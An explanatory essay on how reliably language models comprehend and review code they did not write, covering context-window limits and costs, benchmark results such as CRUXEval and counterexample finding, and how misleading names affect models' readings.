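# Can AI models reliably read code they did not write, given limited context windows?

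## Reading code and the limits of a context window

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. Source code, the instructions programmers write for computers, is also text, so the models that answer questions in English can read and write code too. They now produce a large share of new code. A programmer who inherits an old billing system may ask a model what the system does, where a fault lies, or whether a colleague's edit is safe to accept. Answering these questions takes code comprehension, which means working out what given code does, why it does it, and what a change to it would affect. Code generation is the separate skill of writing new code to meet a description.

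Code comprehension matters most to people who depend on software they did not write and have no time to read. If they let a model read it for them, their understanding of the software is only as good as the model's reading of it. They have reason to ask how accurate that reading is, especially when the code does not fit in the model's context window.

Programmers keep all of a project's files and a record of past changes in a codebase, also called a repository. To alter it, a programmer normally submits a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it is added. The reviewer sees the lines that would change and has to judge how they would affect the rest of the code.

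Models process text in units called tokens, which include words, parts of words, punctuation and white space, according to Google's definition as cited by AI Toolbox (2026). A text therefore has more tokens than words, and a line of code takes roughly ten. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at one time, and the code has to share it with the instructions, the earlier conversation and often the model's own reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for instance, has a single window of 1,048,576 tokens for input, thinking and output together, according to Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Carbon Is Generally Available* (2026). Code outside the window cannot affect the answer unless it was in the model's training data.

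A coding agent is a model that works in a loop, searching and opening files, running commands, editing code, and using the results to choose its next step, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Everything it opens takes up room in its context window. When the window fills, many agents use compaction, which replaces the earlier work with a summary. An agent can therefore process far more text during a task than its window holds at any moment. Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5 model (June 2026) stays focused "across millions of tokens" and improves its work using its own notes. That figure describes the length of a task and does not mean that the window ever held millions of tokens at once.

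### One function, four ways to read it

Whether someone has read a piece of code well depends on what they need to know. Here is a function (a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result) in the programming language Python, with all amounts in cents:

```python
def late_fee(days_late, balance):
    if balance < 500:
        return 0
    fee = 0
    for day in range(1, days_late):
        if day > 3:
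            fee += 25
    if fee > balance // 10:
        fee = balance // 10
    return fee
```

One task is to predict what the function returns. Suppose a customer owes 2,000 cents and is five days late. The balance is not below 500, so the function continues to the loop. In Python, `range(1, 5)` excludes 5, so the loop runs for days 1, 2, 3 and 4. Only day 4 is greater than 3, so the fee is 25. This is below the cap of 200, a tenth of the balance, so the function returns 25. Researchers test models on this kind of question, called output prediction, in which the model must state the result without running the code.

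Finding a fault is a different task because the reader has to know what the code should do. Suppose the company's rule is 25 cents for each day after the third. Being five days late should then cost 50 cents, and the mistake is in the fifth line, where the count stops a day early. On a balance of 2,000 cents, the faulty function and a corrected one both charge nothing for delays of up to three days and 200 cents for delays of twelve days or more. They differ only for delays of four to eleven days, so a reader who checks a single convenient case, such as thirty days, will find nothing wrong.

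A reader might say that the function charges for late payment, with three days' grace, a ceiling, and an exemption for small balances. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why balances under 500 cents are exempt. Small debts may cost more to collect than they bring in, or a regulation may require the exemption. The ten lines of code don't show the reason. They also don't show whether the apparent fault in the fifth line is a mistake, since a company that doesn't charge for the day the customer pays would want the code as it is.

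Finally, a reader may have to predict the effect of a change. For example, a colleague might submit a pull request that replaces the 3 with a 7 to give customers a week's grace. The effect within the function is clear, but another file may e-mail customers on the fourth day to say that fees have begun, which would no longer be true. A reviewer needs to see that file to judge the change, but the pull request doesn't include it.

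A good result on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the others. In this example, predicting the output requires reading ten lines carefully, but judging the pull request requires finding every place that relies on the three-day grace period, in a codebase that may have millions of lines.

### How much code fits

At ten tokens a line, a window of one million tokens holds about 100,000 lines. SitePoint, a site for web developers, estimates 67,000 to 133,000 lines, which implies 7.5 to 15 tokens a line. Both are rules of thumb, and the true number varies with programming language and coding style. *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, equates the same window with about 1,500 A4 pages of prose.

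Many projects fit in a one-million-token window, but large companies' codebases do not. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported that the payments company Stripe had tested the model on a codebase of 50 million lines. At ten tokens per line, that is 500 million tokens, or 500 full windows. The current version, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so passing the whole codebase through it once would cost 500 × $8 = $4,000. Using SitePoint's range instead gives 375 to 750 windows and a cost of $3,000 to $6,000.

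The leading models of late 2026 differ little in the size of their windows and a good deal in price:

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Price per million input tokens | One pass over 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8 | $4,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 | $4 | $2,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | $8, or $16 in long requests | $4,000 or $8,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | $4 | $2,000 |
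| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | from $0.10 | from $50 |

The Claude figures come from the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.1*, and the price of Gemini 4 Carbon, which doubled on December 1, comes from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. According to TrustList's product listing, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's model has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and OpenAI charges double for all input tokens in a request that has more than 272,000 of them. OpenAI's own documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the same limits and surcharge for the model's predecessor. Filling the window on every request therefore takes about 540 requests and costs $8,000, while staying under the surcharge threshold costs $4,000 but takes about 1,840 requests, each covering only about 27,000 lines.

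These sums leave out the model's answers, which cost five times as much per token as the input for every model in the table, except in GPT-6.2 Astra's long requests, where they cost 3.75 times as much. Even so, a few thousand dollars is small compared with the wages of the programmers who maintain 50 million lines, so a company can afford to have a model read its whole codebase once.

A single pass never brings the late-fee function and the e-mail file together if they fall in different windows. To make every part of the code share a window with every other part at least once, a company could cut the codebase into 1,000 blocks of half a window each and submit every possible pair. That would take 499,500 requests of a million tokens each, which at $8 per request comes to about $4 million. Cleverer arrangements would cost less, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the codebase's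 size, and some effects depend on three or four files at once, so in practice an agent has to choose what to read.

Google Cloud's *Long context* lists older ways of coping with a small window, such as summarising earlier content and fetching passages from a database when a question calls for them. It recommends that developers start by "putting all of the tokens into the context window". Developers can do this with a project of 50,000 lines, but Stripe's codebase is too large and still requires the older methods.

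Anthropic reports that in that codebase, Fable 5 completed in one day a migration (a systematic change from one way of doing something to another) that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. So a model can do useful work in a codebase hundreds of times larger than its window. It is harder to tell from this case whether the model understood the codebase. A migration often consists of similar edits in many places, and a model can make each one seeing only the nearby code. Anthropic also gives no figures for how much of the code the model opened or how many mistakes remained in its work.

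### What "reliably" can mean

Reading code reliably can mean having high average accuracy, staying consistent when irrelevant details change, or rarely missing something important. A model can do one of these without doing the others.

Average accuracy is the share of questions in a set that the model answers correctly. It is the easiest quality to measure, and most published test scores are average accuracies.

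Consistency means giving the same answer after a behaviour-preserving change, which is an edit that alters a program's text but not what the program does. For example, if a programmer renames `late_fee` to `f` and `days_late` to `x` throughout, the function still returns 25 for a customer who is five days late with 2,000 cents. A reader who followed the steps the first time should get 25 again. An average score can hide inconsistency. Suppose a model answers correctly for 90 of 100 programs before renaming and 90 after, but for only 80 both times. Its score is unchanged, yet for 20 programs it was right with one set of names and wrong with the other.

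The rate of costly misses matters most to a reviewer. A miss is a faulty change that the reviewer passes, and a false alarm is a sound change that the reviewer flags. If 20 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious fault, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time but misses all 20. Rejecting everything would catch them but raise 980 false alarms, and people would stop listening to the reviewer. Misses also differ in cost. The mistake in the late-fee function loses the company 25 cents at a time, whereas one that exposes customers' card numbers could ruin it. Because serious faults are usually rare, average accuracy over all changes shows very little about how well a reviewer catches them.

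This last standard gets harder to meet as the code grows, because a reader can find a fault by succeeding in one place but can certify that there are none only by missing nothing anywhere. Suppose a large codebase filled 500 context windows, each containing one fault, and a model caught each fault with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. It would miss five on average, and its chance of catching them all would be 0.99^500, or less than 1%.

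### The sceptical argument

Mark Seemann's *AI-friendly code?* (ploeh blog, 2026) describes a complaint that models get worse at extending a system without breaking something else as the system grows, which some people blame on the context window. Seemann reports this second-hand and is not alarmed by it. Human short-term memory is tiny too, and Seemann's remedy for human readers is to build software so that each part, at every level, consists of only a few smaller parts. Seemann suggests this might also help models.

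A thorough sceptic would go further than the complaint that Seemann describes, and would include code that fits in the window. The full argument has six premises, the last two of which rest on those before them:

1. Skill at writing code does not bring skill at reading it.
2. A reader who is not the author lacks knowledge that the code does not contain.
3. Models use long inputs unevenly.
4. Search and notes do not make up for what a model leaves out.
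5. So nobody can rely on a model's verdict on a codebase.
6. So people who depend on that verdict do not oversee the software.

In support of premise 1, the sceptic points out that a model trained on many programs can produce a plausible late-fee function from learned patterns, but it has to follow the steps of an unfamiliar function to say what that function does with a particular customer. Premise 2 concerns details such as the exemption under 500 cents and the day of payment. The person who wrote the function presumably knew the reasons for them, but a later reader has to guess. Both premises apply to short and long programs alike.

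The next two premises concern size. Premise 3 is that a model may not make proper use of a line even when it is in the window. SitePoint warns developers that material in the middle of a long input tends to get less attention than material at either end. Premise 4 concerns what is left outside the window. A search finds only what the searcher thought to look for, and a search for `late_fee` will miss the file that sends the e-mail on the fourth day if that file never mentions the term. Notes and summaries have a similar weakness, because whoever writes them must decide what to leave out before knowing what will matter. A codebase of 50,000 lines can fit entirely in the window, which avoids these omissions, but the model may still use some parts of it less well than others.

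Premise 5 makes a stronger or weaker claim depending on what "rely" means. If the premise means that models are wrong about most code, the sceptic needs evidence that their average accuracy is low. If it means that a model's approval does not rule out a disastrous fault, a few missed faults in critical code would be enough to support it, however high the average accuracy.

Premise 6 extends the argument from software to the people responsible for it. The sceptic uses "oversee" to mean being able to notice a harmful or faulty change and stop it. Managers who approve whatever a model approves can do this only if the model reads the code reliably. The inference also depends on the managers having no other check, such as tests that run the code or a colleague who reads the critical parts.

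## Whether reading code is harder for a model than writing it

The sceptic's first premise was that being good at writing code does not make a model good at reading it. In the mild version, this means only that a model can be good at one and poor at the other. The strong version is that reading is harder than writing, so models will always do it worse. There is one argument from computer science for the strong version and one against it.

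### What theory implies

Reading code is arguably harder than writing it because the writer can choose a program that is easy to check. A programmer who wants to charge 25 cents for each day after the third can write `25 * max(0, days_late - 3)` and see at a glance that it is right. Countless other programs compute the same fee, some of them badly tangled, and a reader has to understand whichever one the writer chose.

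Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what any such reader can achieve. According to the theorem, if a property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Suppose, for example, that a procedure could decide whether any given program always returns the correct late fee. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, calculates the fee correctly. The new program is correct exactly when P finishes, so the procedure could also be used to decide whether P finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

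This matters less for ordinary code, because the theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about all programs, and the programs that defeat a given procedure may be ones nobody would write. The loop in `late_fee` always ends, and a patient reader can go through its cases. A procedure may also answer "don't know" when a program is too hard, as tools that prove facts about software often do. The theorem applies to anyone who reads by following a procedure, so it gives no reason to expect a model to read worse than a programmer.

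The opposing argument is that checking an answer often takes less work than finding one, as with a sudoku. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the difference between recognising and recalling in human memory, and to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, mention an extreme case, the Post correspondence problem. Given two lists of strings, such as (a, ab, bba) and (baa, aa, bb), the task is to find a sequence of positions that spells the same text from both. The sequence 3, 2, 3, 1 works here because both lists give bbaabbbaa. Checking this takes seconds, but no algorithm can determine, for every pair of lists, whether such a sequence exists.

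Language model researchers often also hold that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) calls this "verification asymmetry", and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes it as the recurring finding in a large literature. If reading code is a kind of checking, models should be better at reading code than at writing it.

But the person with the sudoku has a filled grid, which is all they need to check the answer. A reviewer has a program and a claim that it works for all inputs, and usually has nothing so short that would prove the claim. One bad input would disprove it. For `late_fee`, a customer who owes 2,000 cents and is four days late is such an input. The function charges nothing, when the fee under the company's rule is 25 cents. Anyone can confirm that in a minute, but somebody has to think of trying four days. A reader who looks for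 faults therefore has to find the bad input, which is harder than checking it. The argument does support the view that a model should be good at confirming a fault that someone else has pointed out.

Models also get help when writing code that they lack when reading it. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes a model proposing likely programs and a separate checker, such as a compiler or a set of tests, confirming which ones work. If a model writes a correct program on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of writing at least one correct program over ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, and good tests will identify a correct one. A model that reports a fault in code it has read can likewise supply an input that someone can run to confirm the fault, but a model that reports no faults has no comparable way to prove it.

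### How researchers test comprehension

The best-known test is *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), which uses 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The researchers had a model generate a large pool of functions and kept those that a good programmer could work through in about a minute without notes. Each function yields two questions. Output prediction asks what the function returns for a given input, and input prediction asks for any input that would produce a given result. The researchers score both by running the code, so any valid input counts as correct.

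Here is one of the functions with its names changed:

```python
def extend(items):
    n = len(items)
    for i in range(1 - n, 0):
        items.append(items[i])
    return items
```

The question is what it returns for the list [2, 6, 1, 3, 1]. The list has five elements, so the loop runs with `i` equal to −4, −3, −2 and −1. In Python a negative position counts from the end of the list, and `append` adds an element at the end, which means that the end moves on every round:

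| `i` | Element at position `i` | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6] |
| −3 | 3 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3] |
| −2 | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6] |
| −1 | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6] |

The last row is the correct answer. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1], which is what the function would return if the list did not change while the loop copied from it. Someone reading quickly could easily make the same mistake.

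Multiple-choice tests cover more kinds of knowledge. *CodeMMLU*, by Nguyen Manh, Phan Chau and colleagues, covers programming languages, databases and software design. It also includes questions adapted from existing coding exercises, with plausible wrong options written by a model. One weakness of the format is that weaker models' accuracy varied widely when the researchers changed the order of the options, which wouldn't have happened if those models had worked out the answers. The best models' accuracy varied much less.

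Maveli and colleagues wanted a test that models could not pass by pattern matching, so they chose data compression, where one program encodes a text and another decodes it back to exactly what it was. In run-length encoding, the simplest of their four methods, "aaabb" becomes a list saying three a's, then two b's. They give a model one of the two programs and ask it either to follow that program or to invert it. For example, a model might have only the encoder and have to recover the text from its encoded form. They reason that a model that understands the encoder should be able to do this. Following and inverting each program makes four tasks for each method, which they test with 250 texts.

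The researchers gave 15 open models of 1 to 33 billion parameters five attempts at each question, and the results were still poor. QwQ-32B, the strongest, correctly encoded 57.6% of the texts with run-length encoding and decoded 53.2%. None of the models correctly encoded any text with Huffman coding, which requires building a table of frequencies and then a tree. Models often passed the encoding and decoding tasks separately but failed the round trip. Further training on worked examples raised QwQ-32B's score to 80% on run-length encoding but left it at zero on Huffman encoding.

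These scores may not measure how well a model reads code. In all eight comparisons, QwQ-32B did at least as well when it was given the opposite program to the one it had to carry out, although inverting a program should be harder than following it if the model is working from that program. It encoded 66.8% of the texts by run-length encoding when it had only the decoder, and decoded 61.2% when it had only the encoder. Maveli and colleagues suggest that the decoder is simpler to invert than the encoder is to simulate, but this can't explain the second result. The model may already have known run-length encoding and made little use of the program supplied. The scores also depend on sustained accuracy, because the texts are several hundred characters long and a single error makes an answer wrong. None of the 15 models tested was a leading one even at the time.

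Percentages from different tests mean little when compared directly. Guessing scores 50% on yes-or-no questions, 25% on questions with four options, and almost nothing when the answer is a list of nine numbers. Researchers also control how hard their items are, and can make output prediction harder by giving the same program a longer input. If a model writes correct programs for 60% of one set of problems and correctly predicts 80% of the outputs in another set, those results don't show that it reads code better than it writes it.

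### The same models reading and writing

Comparing both skills in one model, or in two versions of one model, is more informative. Gu and colleagues compared their results with published scores on HumanEval, a test of 164 short tasks in writing Python code. One of the models, WizardCoder 34B, is Meta's Code Llama 34B with extra training on material from OpenAI's models. That training raised its HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%, but WizardCoder was not significantly better than Code Llama at predicting inputs or outputs.

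*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) reports that Meta's researchers later produced the opposite effect while developing their Code World Model (CWM). They trained an 8-billion-parameter version on step-by-step records of Python programs running. Its score on CRUXEval's output prediction rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix reported problems in real projects, went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

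Training can therefore improve either skill without changing the other. This is good evidence for the mild version of the premise, though it comes from small models with narrow extra training. Among models without such training, Gu and colleagues found that those with higher HumanEval scores tended to do better on CRUXEval too. Nguyen Manh and colleagues found a much weaker link, with a correlation of about 0.1 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) between success at writing HumanEval programs and success on multiple-choice questions about the same problems. The multiple-choice format may explain some of that weakness, since the order of the options mattered so much.

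*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison least favorable to models as readers of code. The researchers collected 324 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, each with an incorrect program submitted by a contestant. The model had to produce a counterexample, meaning a permitted input on which the program fails. The researchers could check each attempt automatically by running the incorrect program against a correct one. They used each model's contest rating to estimate how many of the same problems it could solve.

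Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, studied an easier kind of reading. They had models write solutions to contest problems and then predict what those solutions would print for the sample inputs in the problem statement. The table puts the two studies side by side, with each model's best result on the counterexample task when it did not have a correct solution to look at:

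| Model | Writes a correct program | Reading task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | find a counterexample | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | find a counterexample | 8.6% |
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | find a counterexample | 8.9% |
| CWM, first problem set | 49.0% | predict its own program's output | 57.7% |
| CWM, second problem set | 57.4% | predict its own program's output | 68.6% |

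CWM and o3-mini each write a correct program for about half of their problems, but their reading scores are 58% and 9%. The problem sets differ, but most of the gap surely comes from the reading tasks. CWM had to follow a program on a small given input, which a model that writes code well can often do. o3-mini had to find an input that makes a program fail, which is harder. It solves seven times as large a share of problems as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but finds less than twice as large a share of counterexamples. Even when the researchers also gave o3-mini a correct solution, it reached only 9.3%, so not knowing the right answer doesn't explain its low score.

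The 9% figure comes from faults that are harder than the typical mistake. Sinha and colleagues preferred wrong programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them, and they threw out any that random inputs could expose. A reviewer is most useful for faults like these, which other checks have missed. The models date from early 2025, and contest performance has improved greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what a leading model would score now.

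In some comparisons, models do better at reading code than at writing it. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review the security of 89 programs they had written, all of which a theorem prover had shown to contain security flaws. Each model reviewed its own programs. The models called 70 of the 89 (78.7%) vulnerable, so they could usually recognise a flaw that they had failed to avoid. However, because every program had a flaw, a model that calls all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. The result is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms on secure programs.

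In mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they produced correct steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that approved every step would be right as often as the steps were. A judging score just above the solving score therefore shows only that the model does slightly better than it would by approving everything.

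These results show that whether reading code is harder for a model than writing it depends on the kind of reading. Predicting a program's output seems to be no harder for a model than writing the program. But models were much worse at finding hidden faults than at writing code, at least those of early 2025.

### Which tests current models have nearly solved

GPT-4 got 63% of CRUXEval's output questions right when it answered directly, and 82% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Much smaller models now come close to that. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to trace programs block by block, which raised its score from 68.7% to 76.9%. The trained model scored 86.3% on a similar test drawn from contest problems.

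For leading models the most recent evidence is *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026. Its 400 cases come from 371 programs, mostly contest solutions in Python and C++, and the models had no tools. Each case has four questions. Two ask for the program's final output, once for an input that gives a short run and once for an input that gives a long one. The others stop the long run at a chosen point, inside a loop or just after it, and ask for the values of several variables. These are the scores with written reasoning switched on:

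| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is older than the GPT-6.2 Astra in the price table above, so these figures are probably a little behind the state of the art. It still got 93% on short runs of programs that are mostly longer and harder than CRUXEval's, which suggests that current models would fail few CRUXEval items. Models also do well on yes-or-no questions about whether a program gives a certain output. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mächtle, Serr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model GPT-OSS 120B answers 96% of them correctly. Both formats will soon be too easy to separate the leading models.

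Long runs remain a problem, and the code can't be the reason, since it is identical in the first two columns. One program in the set reads a string of 0s and 1s, updates two counters at each character, and adds one of them to a total. For the string 00110, the total is 9. For 01 repeated 501 times, the program runs its loop 1,002 times and prints 251,502. A reader could work through every step, with a chance of error at each, or could notice a pattern in the amounts added. The odd-numbered characters add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, and each even-numbered character adds 2, so the total is 250,500 + 1,002 = 251,502. The scores don't show which method a model uses, or whether the program was in its training data, which is possible because contest solutions are public.

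One group of 120 questions tested models on a single routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing networks, with 30 different inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 correctly with reasoning on, and no other model answered any. One routine can't represent library code in general, but the result matters because most of the items in these tests are contest programs, which are self-contained and usually short.

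### Predicting which programs a model will misread

If models misread the same programs that people find difficult, a company could have its programmers check those and leave the rest to the model. Programmers have long used measures of a program's complexity for a similar purpose. One of them, cyclomatic complexity, counts the points where a program can branch and adds one. The `late_fee` function has three `if` statements and a loop, so its complexity is 5.

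Mächtle and colleagues tested whether such measures predict a model's mistakes. They showed models a Python program, an input and a claimed output, and asked whether the output was right. The false outputs were real outputs of the same program for other inputs, so they looked plausible. For each question, they calculated about 300 measures, including length, number of branches and the structure of the program. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measures whether the model would answer correctly. They also trained UniXcoder, a small language model for code, to make the same prediction from the text of the question.

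The results are reported as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, with ties counting as half. For example, if the predictor gives two correctly answered questions chances of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrongly answered ones 0.7 and 0.2, it ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly. It fails only on 0.6 against 0.7, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

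The complexity measures reached 0.63 on average after the researchers narrowed them to the most useful 17 or so. With all of them, the figure was 0.55, barely better than chance. Length helped most, as models did somewhat worse on longer programs. UniXcoder reached 0.86. The models' mistakes therefore follow patterns that another model can learn, but measures designed around human difficulty don't capture most of them.

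Part of UniXcoder's lead may come simply from its ability to recognise true outputs. The study's table also gives each model's precision (the share of accepted outputs that are true) and recall (the share of true outputs that it accepts). For the large models, these figures fit the reported accuracies on an evenly divided test set only if the two columns were swapped. If so, Llama 3.3 70B, which was right 73.8% of the time, rejected nearly half of the true outputs and accepted only about 4% of the false ones. Most of its failures would then be on true outputs, so a predictor could find them by recognising which outputs were true. UniXcoder can do this fairly well, since it scored 81.5% when the researchers trained it on the original questions.

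The complexity measures score low regardless of this, and the October 2026 test also found little link between cyclomatic complexity and error. A link appeared in 12 of 94 combinations of model, program collection and question type, where chance alone would produce about five. This makes sense for output prediction, because a program's complexity doesn't change with its input; `late_fee` has a complexity of 5 whether the customer is five days late or five hundred. Complexity scores are therefore a poor guide for a company deciding which files a person should read after the model.

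### Written reasoning and running the code

The reasoning setting, which the user controls, produced the largest differences in the October 2026 results. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.8% of all questions correctly with reasoning on and 25.2% at its lowest reasoning setting. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 63.8% to 8.6%. The `extend` function shows why reasoning helps. A model that answers immediately has to get four dependent changes right at once, but if it writes down the list after each round, it only needs to look up one element at a time. Anyone quoting a code comprehension score should therefore say whether the model could reason first.

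Reasoning helps less when there are no steps to follow. In *CodeMMLU*, it often lowered accuracy, and longer reasoning was not better. Gu and colleagues found that it did not improve GPT-3.5's input prediction, which requires working backwards. Some errors also persist with reasoning. GPT-4 wrongly stated in its written reasoning that the string "uMeGndkGh" ends in "kG", and it failed all ten attempts at each of 54 output prediction questions. In compression tests by Maveli and colleagues, asking a model to criticise its own answer improved results modestly, with nearly all of the gain in the first round.

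One objection to all of these tests is that a computer can run the code. Gu and colleagues raised it in 2024 and replied that a good model should still understand code as a strong programmer does. The objection is stronger now that models work as agents. *Codoku* (2026) points out that output-prediction tests supply a complete program, so an agent can execute it and skip the reasoning. The `extend` question therefore doesn't test comprehension when an agent has the tools to run the code.

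Running code is not always possible, though. Maimon and colleagues note that a program may be incomplete, depend on other software that is hard to install, need isolation for safety, or take hours to run. They trained CWM to predict what its own contest solutions would print and then revise them based on those predictions. It solved 63.2% of one set of problems this way, compared with 65.3% when it could see real outputs. The same routine lowered the scores of models without this training. Qwen3-32B lost 10.6 percentage points on that set, and the researchers saw such models mispredict outputs and ignore the feedback.

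Even when the code can be run, someone has to choose the input. Sinha and colleagues let their models execute any code they chose up to ten times per problem, and o3-mini found no more counterexamples than it had by reasoning alone. Running `late_fee` for a customer who owes 2,000 cents and is thirty days late would not expose its fault. The best reason to try a shorter delay is noticing, while reading the code, that the loop stops a day early.

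## Following the program or guessing from names and familiar patterns

A model can describe a piece of code correctly without working through it. If someone asks what `late_fee` does, the model could work through the loop and the cap, or it could read the name and describe how late fees usually work. The first method is following the program, which means deriving the answer from the operations in the code. The second is recognising it, which means matching its names, style or general shape to familiar code and answering with what such code usually does. Both methods usually give the same answer on ordinary code, so a high score doesn't show which one a model relies on. The sceptic suspects that models mostly recognise code, which would explain how a model could write code well but read it badly.

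### How to tell them apart

The two methods give different answers when a name is wrong. This function looks as if it sorts a list of scores:

```python
def sort_scores(scores):
    ordered = []
    for score in scores:
        if not ordered or score >= ordered[-1]:
            ordered.append(score)
    return ordered
```

In fact it drops some scores. Given [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], it keeps the 3, drops the 1 because 1 is smaller than the last score kept (`ordered[-1]`), keeps the 4, drops the second 1 and keeps the 5. It returns [3, 4, 5], whereas sorting would give [1, 1, 3, 4, 5]. A careless check could miss this, because the result is always in ascending order and an already sorted list comes back unchanged.

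If we rename the function to `f` and its variables to `a`, `b` and `x`, a model that follows the code still outputs [3, 4, 5]. A model that relies on names is likely to output [1, 1, 3, 4, 5] before the change, but may output the right answer afterwards, when nothing suggests sorting. The main test for recognition is to change the code without changing its behaviour and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

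Researchers have to compare answers one by one, since an average can hide changes in individual answers. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small models on descriptions of computer hardware. After renaming, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, rose by 9.8 percentage points, yet 19.5% of its previously correct answers became wrong. Adding redundant parentheses made 27.0% of its previously correct answers wrong. If a model's answers vary by chance, some would become wrong even without an edit, so careful researchers also test the model on the unchanged code twice.

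A model that still answers correctly after the names in the code are changed may be recognizing a familiar pattern rather than following the program. Many programmers would recognize a standard sorting method by its two nested loops, whatever the names, and a model might too. Researchers can test for this by restructuring the code, deleting a line from a familiar function, or writing programs that don't resemble any public code. *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports that even when models judge correctly whether code has a security flaw, their reasoning is often wrong.

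### What wrong names do to a model's answers

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a set of renaming tests called Face/Off. They took functions from public projects and gave each one four sets of names:

- the original names;
- similar names, so that `sort_scores` might become `order_marks`;
- anonymous placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`;
- misleading names, borrowed from an unrelated function.

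The large models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. All four date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model (one trained to write out its working before answering).

On one task, GPT-4o-mini had to say whether a description fitted a function, and guessing would score 50%. It was right 88.3% of the time with the original names, 84.7% with similar names, 79.7% with placeholders and 67.9% with misleading names. In nearly all of the extra mistakes, it rejected a true description. The wrong names may have misled it, or it may only have lacked the help of the right ones.

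To find out which, the researchers asked each model to choose between two descriptions, one of the function itself and one of the function that had supplied the misleading names. The table shows how often each model chose correctly and how often, in another task, it correctly finished a function from its opening lines.

| Model | Choosing: original | Choosing: anonymous | Choosing: misleading | Finishing: original | Finishing: anonymous | Finishing: misleading |
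|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% | 66.9% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

Three of the four models chose the right description of a function about as often with placeholders as with the original names, so they could tell what it did from the code alone. With misleading names, the same three chose the wrong description 21% to 27% of the time. The code still contained the evidence they needed, but they gave the names more weight.

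The results for finishing a function are harder to interpret. One function computed the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. When the researchers renamed it `even_odd_count` and called its first variable `even_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo finished it by counting the even and odd numbers. But the researchers had withheld the problem description, and a function's name is a reasonable clue to what its author wanted.

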